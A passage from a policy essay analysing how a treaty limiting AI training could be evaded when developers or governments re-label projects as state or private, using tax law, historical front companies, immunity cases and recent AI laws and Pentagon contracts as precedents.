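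Tax lawyers have long dealt with this problem, and Weisbach (1999), in *Line Drawing, Doctrine, and Efficiency in the Tax Law*, describes its general form. The law taxes two clear cases differently, such as a loan and a share in a company, but a continuous range of arrangements lies between them. Wherever lawmakers draw the line, the arrangements just on either side of it are close substitutes, so taxpayers move to the lower-taxed side. A wholly private laboratory and a wholly governmental one are two such clear cases, and the five steps are a path between them.

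His main example is the American test for whether a business was a corporation, which paid an extra layer of tax, or a partnership. Until the late 1990s the test had four factors, including centralised management and unlimited life, and lawyers could satisfy or fail them almost at will. A company could give itself a limited life on paper by providing that it would dissolve if a member left, while the members agreed among themselves not to let that happen. Businesses spent heavily on lawyers and reorganisation, and the government collected little extra tax as a result.

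The Treasury then replaced the four factors with roughly a test of whether the public could trade shares in the business. A business that needs public investors can't easily give them up to save tax, so fewer businesses changed their behaviour to avoid the new test. Title, payroll and a bare majority of shares resemble the old factors, because a developer can change each of them and carry on as before. Ending public sales is closer to the new test, at least for a company that depends on its customers.

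After step 2 the agency owns the weights, but the company still makes money if the model sells and loses money if it fails. A test could look at who bears those gains and losses instead of who holds title, but it might be no harder to avoid. Tax law has tried this approach to decide whether someone has sold an asset. Weisbach describes investors who kept legal ownership of their shares but passed on all the risk through a matching short sale, which gains exactly what the shares lose. Congress changed the law to count this as a sale. Weisbach doubts that the new rule helped much, because it is more complex and investors can probably avoid it just as easily.

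Detailed definitions can also give lawyers something to design around. The Treasury once proposed regulations to separate debt from shares. Investment bankers soon devised an instrument that counted as debt under the regulations, though Weisbach says no court would have called it debt before. The Treasury withdrew the regulations before they took effect.

In a later paper, *An Efficiency Analysis of the Line Drawing in the Tax Law* (2000), Weisbach assumes that policymakers can usually move the line between two categories but can't abolish the categories. The negotiators of an AI treaty have more freedom, at least formally, because no existing treaty obliges them to distinguish states from companies when they limit training.

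Lawyers call the general practice regulatory arbitrage. In an abstract posted on TaxProf Blog (*Fleischer*, 2010), the law professor Victor Fleischer defines it as exploiting a gap between "the economics of a deal and its regulatory treatment". The parties restructure the deal to cut regulatory costs without changing its substance much. Pollman gives his example of a company that would be better governed if it incorporated in Delaware but chooses Bermuda to save tax. She also quotes his conclusion that such planning is "perfectly rational" as long as the regulatory savings exceed the added transaction costs.

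A company can also have different labels under different laws. Cauble (2017), in *Exploiting Regulatory Inconsistencies*, gives the example of an instrument that counts as debt for tax purposes and as equity under financial regulators' capital rules. A developer might similarly be a state project under the treaty and a private company for its investors. Cauble argues that such inconsistency is not necessarily a problem, which seems right here because company law and a treaty on AI have different purposes and could reasonably classify the same firm differently. A problem arises when the treaty's own classification no longer serves the treaty's purpose.

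### A simple model of when switching pays

Fleischer's comparison of savings and costs leads to a simple model, once it includes the risk that the switch fails. The model and its figures are constructed for illustration. Let v be the value of the exemption to the developer and c the cost of switching. Let p be the probability that someone with the power to do so disregards the switch and treats the developer as if it had never happened, and let s be the penalty in that case. The developer pays c whatever happens. It gains v if the switch holds and pays s if it does not. Switching pays if

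(1 − p)v − c − ps > 0

which is the same as

p < (v − c) / (v + s)

Suppose the exemption is worth $2 billion, switching costs $0.2 billion and the penalty is $1 billion. Switching then pays while p is below 1.8 / 3 = 0.6, so the developer would go ahead even if it thought the switch slightly more likely to fail than to succeed. The table changes one figure at a time.

| Change from the first case | Switching pays while p is below |
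|---|---|
| None | 0.6 |
| No penalty | 0.9 |
| Penalty of $4 billion | 0.3 |
| Switching cost of $1.1 billion | 0.3 |
| Exemption worth $0.5 billion | 0.2 |

Raising the cost of switching by $0.9 billion deters the developer as much as raising the penalty by $3 billion, because the developer is certain to pay the cost but may never pay the penalty. If the cost reaches the value of the exemption, switching never pays, however lenient the enforcement. This supports Weisbach's preference for lines that are expensive to cross. The cost of switching is little more than lawyers' fees at step 2 of the sequence, but by step 5 it includes all the company's future sales, which may be worth more than the exemption.

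A treaty with penalties on the scale of current laws would do little to deter a developer with this much at stake from re-labelling. Morrison Foerster report that New York's amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. With a $3 million penalty and the other figures unchanged, the threshold is just under 0.9, almost the same as with no penalty. New York's law requires disclosure and does not limit training, so an exemption from it is worth far less than $2 billion.

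A developer that switches faces other obstacles besides fees. *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019), Pollman's summary of her paper, lists the constraints that Fleischer identified: legal limits, transaction costs, professional and ethical norms, and politics. Pollman adds public approval. Uber, which classified its drivers as something other than employees, faced more oversight and restrictions on its licence to operate after a series of scandals in 2017. A company that became a "state project" only to escape safety limits could provoke a similar reaction from its customers or staff.

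She also adds that a change in legal status can bring several sets of rules with it. A developer that accepts state ownership to gain an exemption may also have to accept public procurement rules, secrecy requirements and limits on foreign investors. Many companies would not want the label if all of these came with it. However, a government keen to help could waive some of them, which would make switching less burdensome again.

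### When the bound party issues the label

In tax law, the taxpayer who chooses the label wants to pay less, and the tax authority that checks it wants to collect more. Treaties often lack these opposing interests. Under a private-only rule, a government can make a company's work a state project by signing a contract or buying shares, and the same government then decides whether to enforce the treaty against the company. It may also want to use the model itself. Its officials therefore have little reason to disregard a switch they arranged.

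This lowers p. With the original figures, a company that faced an independent regulator and a p of 0.7 would expect to lose $0.3 billion by switching. If its own government issued the label, and only a protest from other Parties could undo it, p might be 0.1, and the company would expect to gain $1.5 billion. The penalty may also shrink, because other Parties can retaliate against the state but usually cannot fine the company.

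The 1946 whaling convention shows how long it can take to overturn a state's own label. It lets each government permit its nationals to kill whales for scientific research. Yew and colleagues cite Japan's repeated use of this exemption to kill about 330 whales a year. Japan began research whaling in the Antarctic in 1987. Australia eventually sued, and in 2014 the International Court of Justice held that the permits for Japan's later Antarctic programme were not for purposes of scientific research. It also held that this question could not depend simply on the view of the state that issued the permits. Other Parties can therefore overturn a label, but here they needed a court with jurisdiction over both states, and the ruling came 27 years after the first hunt.

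A government also has reasons to be careful about re-labelling a company's project as its own. Doing so gives it more responsibility for any harm the project does and encourages rival states to re-label their own companies' projects. These drawbacks affect the state rather than the company, so they deter re-labelling only if the government thinks they outweigh the model's benefits.

### How much coverage a treaty could lose

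Re-labelling can greatly reduce a treaty's coverage because a few developers may hold most of the computing power. In another constructed example, private firms hold 90% of the world's computing power for frontier training and states hold 10%, so a rule that applies only to private developers covers 90%. If firms that hold 70% of the total then obtain state status through contracts, share sales or transfers of title, coverage falls to 20%. Seven agreements would be enough if each of those firms held a tenth of the total.

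The chips are where they were, and the training runs are no smaller. The firms still covered could all obey the treaty, and their governments could truthfully report full compliance, while four fifths of the computing power was outside the limit. Those firms would also have to compete with rivals that could train larger models, which would make an exemption more valuable to them. Some that had not thought it worth switching would start to look for a state sponsor.

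## States that route work through nominally private firms

Under a state-only rule, governments would look for companies to take over their projects. Suppose a treaty forbids state bodies to train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and sets no limit for private developers. A defence ministry runs a national laboratory that had planned a run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The ministry could still get its model in five steps:

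1. It founds a company, or picks an existing one, and makes sure that private investors or retired officials hold the shares.
2. The laboratory's engineers resign and join the company, which leases the laboratory's chips.
3. The ministry pays through advance orders, a loan from a state bank or an investment by another company, so that no line in its budget mentions a training run.
4. It keeps direction of the work by placing former officers among the managers, or by being a customer the company can't afford to lose.
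5. When training ends, it licenses a copy of the weights. The engineers can return to the laboratory if the rules change.

If a treaty gave private developers lighter duties instead of a full exemption, the ministry would still have a reason to take the same steps, but a weaker one, because it would escape only some paperwork and oversight.

The fourth step is the hardest. If the ministry gives the company written orders, the company is plainly acting on the ministry's behalf, and a treaty that used those words would cover the training run. If the ministry gives no orders, the company may train a different model, sell the model to someone else or fail to protect the weights from theft. Either way, the project is less secret than it would be in a military laboratory, because banks, landlords, suppliers and tax officials all learn something about the company.

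### A submarine designer in The Hague

After the First World War, Article 191 of the Treaty of Versailles forbade anyone to build or acquire a submarine in Germany, "even for commercial purposes", so it covered private shipyards as well as the navy. But it applied only in Germany and did not mention design.

In July 1922 three German shipyards set up a Dutch company, NV Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw ("engineering office for shipbuilding", or IvS). The German navy funded it. The technical director, Hans Techel, had headed submarine design at Krupp's Germaniawerft, one of the three yards. At first IvS was Dutch mainly on paper. Its managers worked from Kiel until 1925, when they settled their legal difficulties with the Dutch government and moved a staff of eleven to The Hague. The shipyards continued to do design work at their own sites in Germany.

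IvS sold its designs to foreign navies, and foreign yards built the boats. A Rotterdam yard built two for Turkey in 1927. A yard in Cádiz built a larger one, the E-1, which Turkey bought in 1935 after Spain lost interest. Finnish yards built five more. The customers paid for submarines they wanted, and the German navy saw its future designs tested at sea. The E-1 was a prototype for its Type I, and the small Finnish submarine *Vesikko*, launched in 1933, was a prototype for its Type II. The sales contracts also let IvS employees, many of them navy veterans, help train the crews and take part in trials. This was probably a breach regardless of who employed them, because Article 179 required Germany to stop its nationals from giving naval instruction abroad.

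Some of the navy's money came from secret funds run by Captain Walter Lohmann. A Berlin newspaper exposed his dealings in 1927, and the scandal helped force out the defence minister, but IvS kept operating. In June 1935 Britain signed an agreement that accepted a German submarine fleet, and eleven days later Germany commissioned its first new submarine, a Type II. By then the navy had secretly gathered components, opened a training school and acquired designs that had been tested at sea.

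IvS is often, and fairly, described as a front company. Its work avoided Article 191 because construction moved to countries where the article did not apply, and only design, which the article did not mention, stayed in Germany. Private ownership did not provide an exemption, since the article bound private firms too, but it made sales easier because a foreign navy could buy from a Dutch firm more easily than from the German navy. An AI treaty that limited training runs could leave a similar gap. A company could test new training methods in a state outside the treaty, and its home government could use them as soon as the limit ended or the government withdrew from the treaty.

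### Biopreparat's civilian cover

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 does not exempt any kind of owner. Each Party undertakes "never in any circumstances" to develop or produce germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, and must also prevent anyone under its jurisdiction from doing so. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention and was bound by it from March 1975.

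At about the same time, the Soviet government created Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for the microbiology industry. Generals ran it and the defence ministry set its weapons tasks. It employed tens of thousands of people at sites across the country, and some of them did make vaccines and medicines. Biopreparat was a state body, not even nominally private, but its civilian label made it easier to recruit scientists and to explain equipment that a vaccine factory might also need.

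The cover lasted until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. British and American experts visited several sites in January 1991. In 1992, President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the weapons work had continued after the convention took effect 17 years earlier.

Biopreparat's civilian status did not make its work lawful. The Soviet Union would still have been in breach if a private company had done the same work. The civilian label served only to hide the violation from outsiders. It was effective for so long partly because the convention provides for no routine inspections, and partly because it distinguishes between peaceful and hostile purposes. A fermenter full of bacteria may be lawful or unlawful depending on what the bacteria are for, so a plausible civilian purpose was good cover.

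An AI treaty that dropped its owner-based exemptions would remove the legal advantage of using a private firm, but a state could still use one to hide a training run. The run would be harder to hide if the treaty limited runs by size. A military run could pass for a commercial one, since both use the same chips, but a commercial run above the limit would also be forbidden, so the state would have to hide the run's size as well as its purpose.

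### Private aircraft for the CIA's prisoners

The Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on civil aviation, treats state and private aircraft differently, and each category has one advantage and one drawback.

| | Civil aircraft on an unscheduled flight | State aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Entering another Party's airspace | No prior permission needed | Special authorisation needed |
| Search after landing | Local authorities may search it | Immune from search unless the captain consents |

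A government that wanted to move prisoners in secret would want both advantages. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) flew terrorist suspects between countries without court process, a practice known as rendition. Marty (2006), in *Alleged secret detentions and unlawful inter-state transfers of detainees*, investigated the flights for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly. He found that the CIA used civilian planes. Journalists and campaigners suspected it of operating some of them through "front companies".

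The planes used for rendition flights looked private. *"Rendition Flights" and International Air Law* (Milde, 2008) describes executive jets with 14 or 32 seats, American civil registrations and no airline name or logo. One jet's registration number had changed several times. Some of the jets ostensibly came from Premier Executive Transport Services, a private company in Massachusetts.

Milde, a former head of the legal bureau at the International Civil Aviation Organization, concluded that the planes used for rendition flights were state aircraft. Article 3(b) of the Chicago Convention classes aircraft "used in military, customs and police services" as state aircraft. Milde takes "used" to mean that a plane's status depends on what it is doing on a particular flight, whatever its design, registration or owner, and so can change from one flight to the next. On this reading, the rendition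 flights were police or security operations, and any that entered foreign airspace without special authorisation broke the convention.

The United States had made the same argument after its fighters forced down an airliner in 1985. The Egyptian government had chartered the plane to take suspected terrorists out of the country. American officials said it had been operating as a state aircraft, citing its exclusively state purpose, the armed military personnel on board and the secrecy of the mission.

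A test based on function has an awkward result here, because proving that a "private" jet was really a state aircraft takes it outside most of the convention and might even give it immunity from search. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, addresses this problem in its *Opinion on the International Legal Obligations of Council of Europe Member States* (2006). The commission also looks at function, but it holds that a state which hid a flight's public purpose to avoid asking for permission can't claim state aircraft status afterwards. The country the plane is flying over may treat it as civil, order it to land and search it.

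The Venice Commission adds that the state of registration would breach Article 4, which forbids using civil aviation for purposes inconsistent with the convention's aims. Milde thinks it "very far-fetched" to apply Article 4 to these flights, because its drafters were worried about threats to the security of nations. He is probably right about the drafters, but the commission's argument about immunity doesn't depend on Article 4.

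That argument would apply well to an AI treaty with a rule that covers only private developers. Suppose a ministry secretly runs a project through a company, and the company breaks the limit on private training runs. If inspectors prove that the ministry was in charge, a simple test of function would classify the project as a state project and exempt it. The Venice Commission's approach would hold the ministry to the private label it had chosen, so the limit would still apply.

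In practice, an aircraft that attracted no suspicion was fairly unlikely to be checked, whether it was labelled state or civil. The Council of Europe's *Supplementary report by the Secretary General on the use of his powers* (2006), which drew on member states' own answers, found that most did not seem to verify effectively what foreign state aircraft were doing in their airspace. They could search a civil aircraft only if they had serious grounds for suspicion.

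Marty's second report for the Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), published in 2007, describes how NATO members agreed on 4 October 2001 to give the United States "blanket overflight clearances" for military flights connected with operations against terrorism. As many as 40 countries eventually opened their airspace. Marty argues that the CIA's planes could use these clearances because their function was military, whatever they looked like. He also lists practices that aviation experts had considered anomalies, such as civilian aircraft landing on state duty at military airfields and military cargo planes registered to civilian operators.

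His account of NATO's role relies partly on anonymous officials, because NATO refused to release the text of its decision. If he is right, some of the flights that Milde considers unauthorised may have had permission. The planes would then have looked civil to the public but counted as military when officials asked about them, giving the CIA the benefits of both labels.

The civil label also helped expose the programme. Plane-spotters, journalists and campaigners compiled lists of suspect aircraft from public registers and airport sightings. Marty then obtained the planes' flight plans from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, which also recorded the charges operators paid to use its routes. He combined these with records from about twenty national authorities. Eurocontrol's data did not cover military aircraft, so an air force plane would have been harder to trace. In September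 2006 President George W. Bush publicly acknowledged that the CIA had held suspects in secret.

A state that moved AI training into a company would create similar records, because the company would have to lease a data centre, import chips, file accounts and advertise for staff, whereas a military laboratory could keep much of that secret.

### What armed forces buy from AI companies

Armed forces already get much of their AI from private firms. The most detailed public evidence concerns China. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. They found 1,560 organisations that had won at least one contract and looked more closely at the 338 that had won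 two or more.

Of those 338, 243 were "nontraditional vendors", which the study defines as companies that don't report being owned by the state. They won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned enterprises or research institutions. But state-owned enterprises won contracts worth $242.9 million in total, compared with $100.8 million for nontraditional vendors, and had an average contract more than four times as large. Eleven of the fifteen most successful suppliers were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with ties to the defence sector.

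The study does not cover classified contracts, and about a quarter of the notices give no value. Its definition of a nontraditional vendor is a more serious problem for a state-only rule. McFaul and colleagues relied on what companies say about themselves, and they write that many of the vendors "almost certainly have indirect, informal, or obfuscated ties to the state". Their figures therefore can't separate private firms from nominally private ones. Treaty inspectors would face the same difficulty, and companies would have a stronger reason to hide their ties from them.

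iFlytek Digital, the most successful nontraditional vendor, shows that a company can change owners on paper while people from its former owner still benefit from it. It was a subsidiary of iFlytek, a speech recognition company that the United States placed under export restrictions in 2019. iFlytek reportedly sold its shares in the subsidiary in 2021, but iFlytek executives were among those who ultimately benefited from the new ownership. McFaul and colleagues give no motive for the sale, and it did not move any work out of the state.

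The contracts are also small by the standards of frontier AI, averaging about $170,000 for nontraditional vendors. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the 87-day run on 20,000 chips in the earlier example would cost about $84 million, nearly 500 times as much. Besides language models, the study counts drones, data processing, virtual reality and logistics systems as AI-related. It is good evidence that the PLA buys AI products from private companies, but weak evidence about who trains the PLA's largest models.

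Later research supports this. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports on an analysis of three years of PLA requests, which cover uses from cyber defence to tracking ships. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports that private companies, rather than state-owned ones, lead in supplying the PLA with tools based on the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so an army or its contractors can use them without a contract with DeepSeek.

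The United States depends on private developers for a more basic reason. Bowne (2023) points out in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* that companies fund most AI and develop it for civilian customers, whereas governments paid for the development of many earlier military technologies. For this doctoral thesis on how the Department of Defense can persuade these companies to work with it, he surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms. He found that they saw the department as an attractive customer despite its slow and rigid contracting. The thesis predates the Pentagon's deals and disputes with OpenAI and Anthropic. Bowne also studied attitudes, while CSET counted contracts, so the two studies can't show which military relies more on private firms.

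None of this research documents a state moving AI work into a company to escape an AI rule. States have had little to escape so far, since no treaty in force limits what they may train. Both countries also have ordinary reasons to buy from companies. China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which aims to bring civilian technology and more competition into the defence industry, dates from 2007. The vendors in the CSET study also seem to have competed for their work. They won 61% of the contracts they are known to have bid for, about the same share as state-owned enterprises, although the notices list only the three most competitive bidders.

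A state does not evade a treaty merely by buying from a company. A ministry that licenses a model already on public sale, for example, has not moved any of its own work out of the state. Suspicion would be reasonable if a government closed its own project shortly before a limit took effect and the same engineers then resumed the work at a company with no other large customer. Long-standing trade between armies and AI firms would make such a switch easier to carry out and harder to notice, because the contracts, security clearances and payment channels would already exist.

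### Whether a state would trust a company with a decisive capability

A serious objection is that if a model could determine the outcome of a war, a government might never leave it in private hands, even nominally. Companies can leak, go bankrupt, raise their prices or refuse a particular use.

The historical cases give this objection some support. The CIA let civilian planes carry its most important prisoners, but PACE reports that it kept sole custody of them and would not hand them over even to the US military or the FBI. IvS is a more striking example because its customers included a future enemy. The Soviet navy adapted the E-1 into its own S class, and in January 1945 one of these submarines, the S-13, sank the German transport ship *Wilhelm Gustloff* and killed thousands of people. If the German navy had kept the design to itself, it would not have armed its opponent, but it would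 also have had no foreign customers to pay for the prototypes.

A state can also use firms it already trusts. The German navy worked through shipyards it knew and a company full of its own veterans. A ministry could also give the company only the part of the work that the treaty limits. The company would train a general model above the threshold, and the ministry would then adapt its own copy with classified data in a much smaller run. The company would never see the data or learn how the ministry used the result. However, a rival could still steal the original weights from the company.

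The earlier model of when switching pays can include distrust as a cost. Under the original figures, with an exemption worth $2 billion, switching pays while the chance of failure is below 0.6. Suppose the ministry thinks that using a company adds a 10% risk of a theft that would cost it $10 billion. The expected cost of switching rises by $1 billion to $1.2 billion, and switching pays only while the chance of failure is below about 0.27. If the theft would cost $18 billion, switching never pays. The objection therefore holds for the most dangerous models and the most distrustful governments, but is weaker for models that a state wants but could tolerate losing.

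The safety argument against relying on a private firm is weaker still where companies are already ahead, because a government whose own laboratories can't build a comparable model has no safer alternative. It could take the company over, but if the treaty limits only state projects, a takeover would bring the project under the limit. The government would then have a reason to leave the company private and accept the risk.

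A cautious government would try to reduce that risk by supervising the company more closely. It might post officers at the data centre, approve appointments and require permission for each large run. Each measure would also be evidence that the state was directing the company. A government that only bought the finished model would leave much less evidence, and the company might be private by any test a treaty could set.

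## Firms that seek state sponsorship or contracts to claim an exemption

Under a private-only rule, the company is the one that goes looking for a partner. Suppose a treaty forbids private developers to train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and exempts state projects. The company in the earlier example still wants to make its run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP. It could do so in five steps:

1. Its lawyers work out what the treaty accepts as proof of a state project, such as a contract, a grant, an equity stake or a formal designation.
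2. The company offers a ministry something in return for that proof, for example a copy of the weights, early access to new models or a veto over foreign customers.
3. The ministry agrees, and its government tells the other Parties that the project is a state project.
4. The company trains the model with the same engineers, rented chips and mostly private money as before.
5. It delivers the ministry's copy and sells access to everyone else.

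The government has to act only at step 3. A state that hides its own project in a company risks losing control of it. The state doesn't face that risk here, because the project was already the company's and the company continues to manage it.

| Form of sponsorship | What the company gives up | What the government gains |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Some staff time and computing power | Use of the model for a fraction of what it cost to train |
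| Grant | Progress reports, and perhaps some rights in the results | Influence over the research without having to run it |
| Equity stake | Part of the profits and some votes | Income, and a way to take control later |
| Designation as a national project | Whatever the government asks for | A favour it can grant at no cost and later take back |

In every row, the government also gains a domestic company that can train larger models than its foreign competitors can, at least until those competitors' governments sponsor them too. A designation is the most worrying form because it need not involve any money or work, whereas a contract at least leaves a record of what the government ordered and what it paid.

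### How a small contract could shelter a whole model

Suppose the ministry pays $1 million for a version of the model that sorts intelligence reports. The company makes it by training a copy of the finished model with another 6 × 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the compute used in the original run. At the rental price assumed earlier, the original run cost about $84 million, so the contract would cover little more than 1% of that cost.

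But the company can't train 1% of a general-purpose model for the ministry and the rest for its other customers. The ministry's version gets nearly all its abilities from the original weights, and it would not exist without the whole run. The company's lawyers could therefore honestly argue that a run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP was necessary to perform a $1 million contract. Whether that argument succeeds depends on what the treaty exempts.

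| What the treaty exempts | What the $1 million contract shelters |
|---|---|
| Any developer with a government contract | Every run the company makes, including for models the ministry never sees |
| Any model supplied under a government contract | The original run, and every copy of the model that the company sells to the public |
| Only the work that a government contract orders | The further training of the ministry's copy |

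Under the last version, the company gains nothing, because the further training is well below the limit and needs no exemption, and the original run is still forbidden. Drafters who want to exempt government work without exempting whole companies should therefore limit the exemption to the contracted work.

The parties could get around even that wording by rewriting the contract so that the ministry orders "a general-purpose model" for the same $1 million, which would turn the original run into contracted work. To prevent this, a treaty could require the government to pay for most of the run. But a rich government might pay the full $84 million, and the company could still sell the same weights to the public unless the treaty also restricted commercial use.

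### Companies that tried to borrow a sovereign's immunity

Sovereign immunity generally prevents people from suing a state without its consent. It differs from a treaty exemption, but it also gives companies a reason to claim a government's status. American courts have had to decide how closely a company must be tied to a government to share its immunity.

WhatsApp and its parent company sued NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the spyware Pegasus, in a federal court in California in October 2019. They alleged that NSO had used WhatsApp's servers to send spyware to about 1,400 phones. NSO replied that it sold Pegasus only to governments and acted as their agent, so it should share the immunity that foreign officials have for official acts. The trial judge rejected this claim in 2020, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, also rejected it in November 2021.

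The appeals court relied on the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976. Under the act, an entity other than the state itself can qualify for immunity if it is an organ of a foreign state or if a foreign state owns most of its shares. NSO met neither condition, and what its customers did with the product did not change that. The court held that Congress had meant these rules to be complete, so a company that failed to meet them could not claim an older immunity developed by judges.

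The US government advised the Supreme Court not to hear NSO's appeal, noting that no foreign state had supported the company's claim, and the court rejected the appeal in January 2023. A jury awarded WhatsApp about $168 million in 2025. Nearly all of that was punitive damages, which the trial judge later cut to about $4 million, but she also ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp.

If an AI treaty used the same test, a company might become a state project by selling a ministry 51% of its shares, but not by having the ministry as a customer. In *Dole Food v. Patrickson* (2003), the Supreme Court held that a company's status under the act depends on who owns it when the plaintiff files the suit. If a treaty tested ownership on the day of an inspection, a company could train its model first and sell the shares afterwards. Drafters would do better to test ownership when training begins. The act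 also withholds immunity for most commercial activity, even from state-owned companies, so majority state ownership would not have protected everything NSO did.

In September 2017 the drug company Allergan transferred its patents on Restasis, an eye medicine, to the Saint Regis Mohawk Tribe in New York State. The tribe immediately licensed them back to Allergan, which paid the tribe $13.75 million upfront and promised royalties of up to $15 million a year. Makers of generic drugs had already challenged the patents before the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, a body within the US patent office that can cancel patents. The tribe, which has sovereign immunity under American law, then asked the board to drop the case.

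The board refused in February 2018. It held that tribal immunity did not apply to its proceedings, and that the licence had left Allergan as the effective owner of the patents. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, upheld the refusal that July, but only on the question of immunity. It reasoned that the board's review is more like an enforcement action by a federal agency than a lawsuit between private parties, and that a tribe's immunity does not protect it from the federal government. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2019. By then the patents had little value, because a federal judge in Texas had ruled them invalid in October 2017 in a separate case that Allergan had brought.

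Of these cases, *Saint Regis* is the closest to transferring an AI model on paper only. The company transferred title to a sovereign, took a licence back and carried on with its business. The board did not treat the title as decisive, but the Federal Circuit never decided whether the board was right. The case is therefore weaker authority against such deals than it first appears.

The payments also suggest what a label costs when many sovereigns can supply it. Restasis brought in about $1.5 billion a year, so the maximum royalty was roughly 1% of sales. The United States recognises more than 500 tribes, and if the Saint Regis Mohawks had refused, Allergan could have asked another. An AI treaty with 100 Parties could create a similar market if it accepted sponsorship by any of them. A company refused by its own government could look for a smaller state with no AI industry that would welcome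 the income.

GEO Group, a private prison company, holds immigration detainees in Aurora, Colorado, under a contract with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). In 2014 a former detainee, Alejandro Menocal, sued over two of its policies. One required detainees to clean the common areas without pay or face up to 72 hours in solitary confinement. The other paid them $1 a day for jobs such as cooking and laundry. GEO argued that, as a contractor, it shared the government's immunity because ICE had authorised and directed both policies.

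The Supreme Court ruled against GEO on 25 February 2026. All nine justices agreed on the result, according to the opinion on FindLaw, a legal website. The Court had to decide whether GEO could appeal before trial. A company generally can if it claims immunity from the lawsuit itself, but not if it claims only a defence against liability. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a contractor has only a defence, which applies if the government validly authorised the work and the contractor stayed within its instructions. She added that the government's immunity does not pass to its agents.

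The trial judge had already rejected GEO's defence, finding that the contract contained no instruction to adopt the two policies and that the company developed them independently. The trial will decide whether the policies broke the laws on forced labour and unjust enrichment. If GEO loses, it can then appeal the rejection of its defence.

Kagan's reasoning applies well to an AI treaty. If a ministry hired a company to sort intelligence reports, a training run that the company planned for its own business would fall outside the ministry's instructions, just as the work policies fell outside ICE's instructions. But the reasoning does not help when the government orders the run itself, because a private-only rule leaves the government free to train the model, and it can therefore validly authorise a contractor to do so.

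### Who would judge the claim under a treaty

NSO, Allergan and GEO all had to persuade judges who had no stake in the outcome. Their opponents had a strong interest in challenging their claims, access to the contracts, and money for lawyers. The US government argued against NSO, and it supported Menocal against GEO, its own contractor. Governments have reason to keep companies from claiming their immunity, because companies can embarrass them and do not answer to voters.

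A treaty may have none of these safeguards. The government that grants the label wants it to be accepted, as with Japan's whaling permits. The other Parties may never see the contract, and a rival company that sued in its national courts would first have to show that national law gave it the right to enforce the treaty.

The cases are better evidence of how to write a test than of how often companies would fail it, because each company lost before an independent tribunal. A government assessing its own contractor under the same test might well have reached the opposite result.

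### California's exception for federal contracts

At least one AI law already lets some government contracts override its rules. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models to publish information about their models and report serious incidents. Under section 5(d), the act does not apply "to the extent that it strictly conflicts with the terms of a ..." between a frontier developer and a federal government body (text in Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025). A contract with a state agency or a foreign ministry has no such effect.

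Without the clause, a developer with a classified contract might be unable to obey both the contract and the act. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and deploying it as making it available to a third party. A federal agency appears to count as a third party, so a developer that delivered a new model to a military agency would have to publish a report on its website with the release date and intended uses, even if the contract were classified.

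The words "extent" and "strictly" keep the clause narrow. "Extent" means that the developer is excused only from the conflicting duty and must still follow the rest of the act. "Strictly" suggests that complying with both obligations must be impossible, not merely awkward. Developers will often be able to comply with both, because the act already lets them redact their reports to protect national security, as long as they describe and justify the redactions where they can and keep the full text for five years. A contract to supply a chatbot to a federal office would not by itself create a conflict.

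The clause does not mention the size of the contract or who proposed its terms. Suppose a $1 million contract forbids the developer to publish any risk assessment of a model because the results would reveal weaknesses in the military's copy, and the public version uses the same weights. Read literally, the clause could excuse the developer from publishing the assessment for the public version too. A court might avoid this by asking whether a redacted report would satisfy both obligations, but the contract could also forbid redacted reports. The developer could have requested the ban.

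Another exception applies without any contract. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The definition excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". The New York and Illinois laws have the same exclusion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A developer assessing its model under these laws does not have to count risks from a federal agency's lawful use of it, but must still count risks from criminal use or a loss of control.

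Neither exception would do much for a company trying to escape the law, because SB 53 does not limit training and caps fines at $1 million per violation. SB 53 also handles federal rules on incident reporting more safely. California's Office of Emergency Services may let developers follow a federal standard instead of the state's, but only if that standard is at least equivalent, and a developer that then fails to meet it violates the state law. A treaty could similarly let a state-sponsored company follow its government's safety rules if they are as strict as the treaty's.

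### What a government can demand of its contractors

In mid-2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to four developers of frontier models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Anthropic signed in July, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). If a treaty had exempted every developer with a government contract, all four would have qualified within a few weeks without changing who trained their models or why.

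Anthropic's contract barred the use of its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the head of the Pentagon, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put the words "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion, gives the dates of what followed:

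- On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 27 February to accept the new term.
- On 26 February Anthropic refused.
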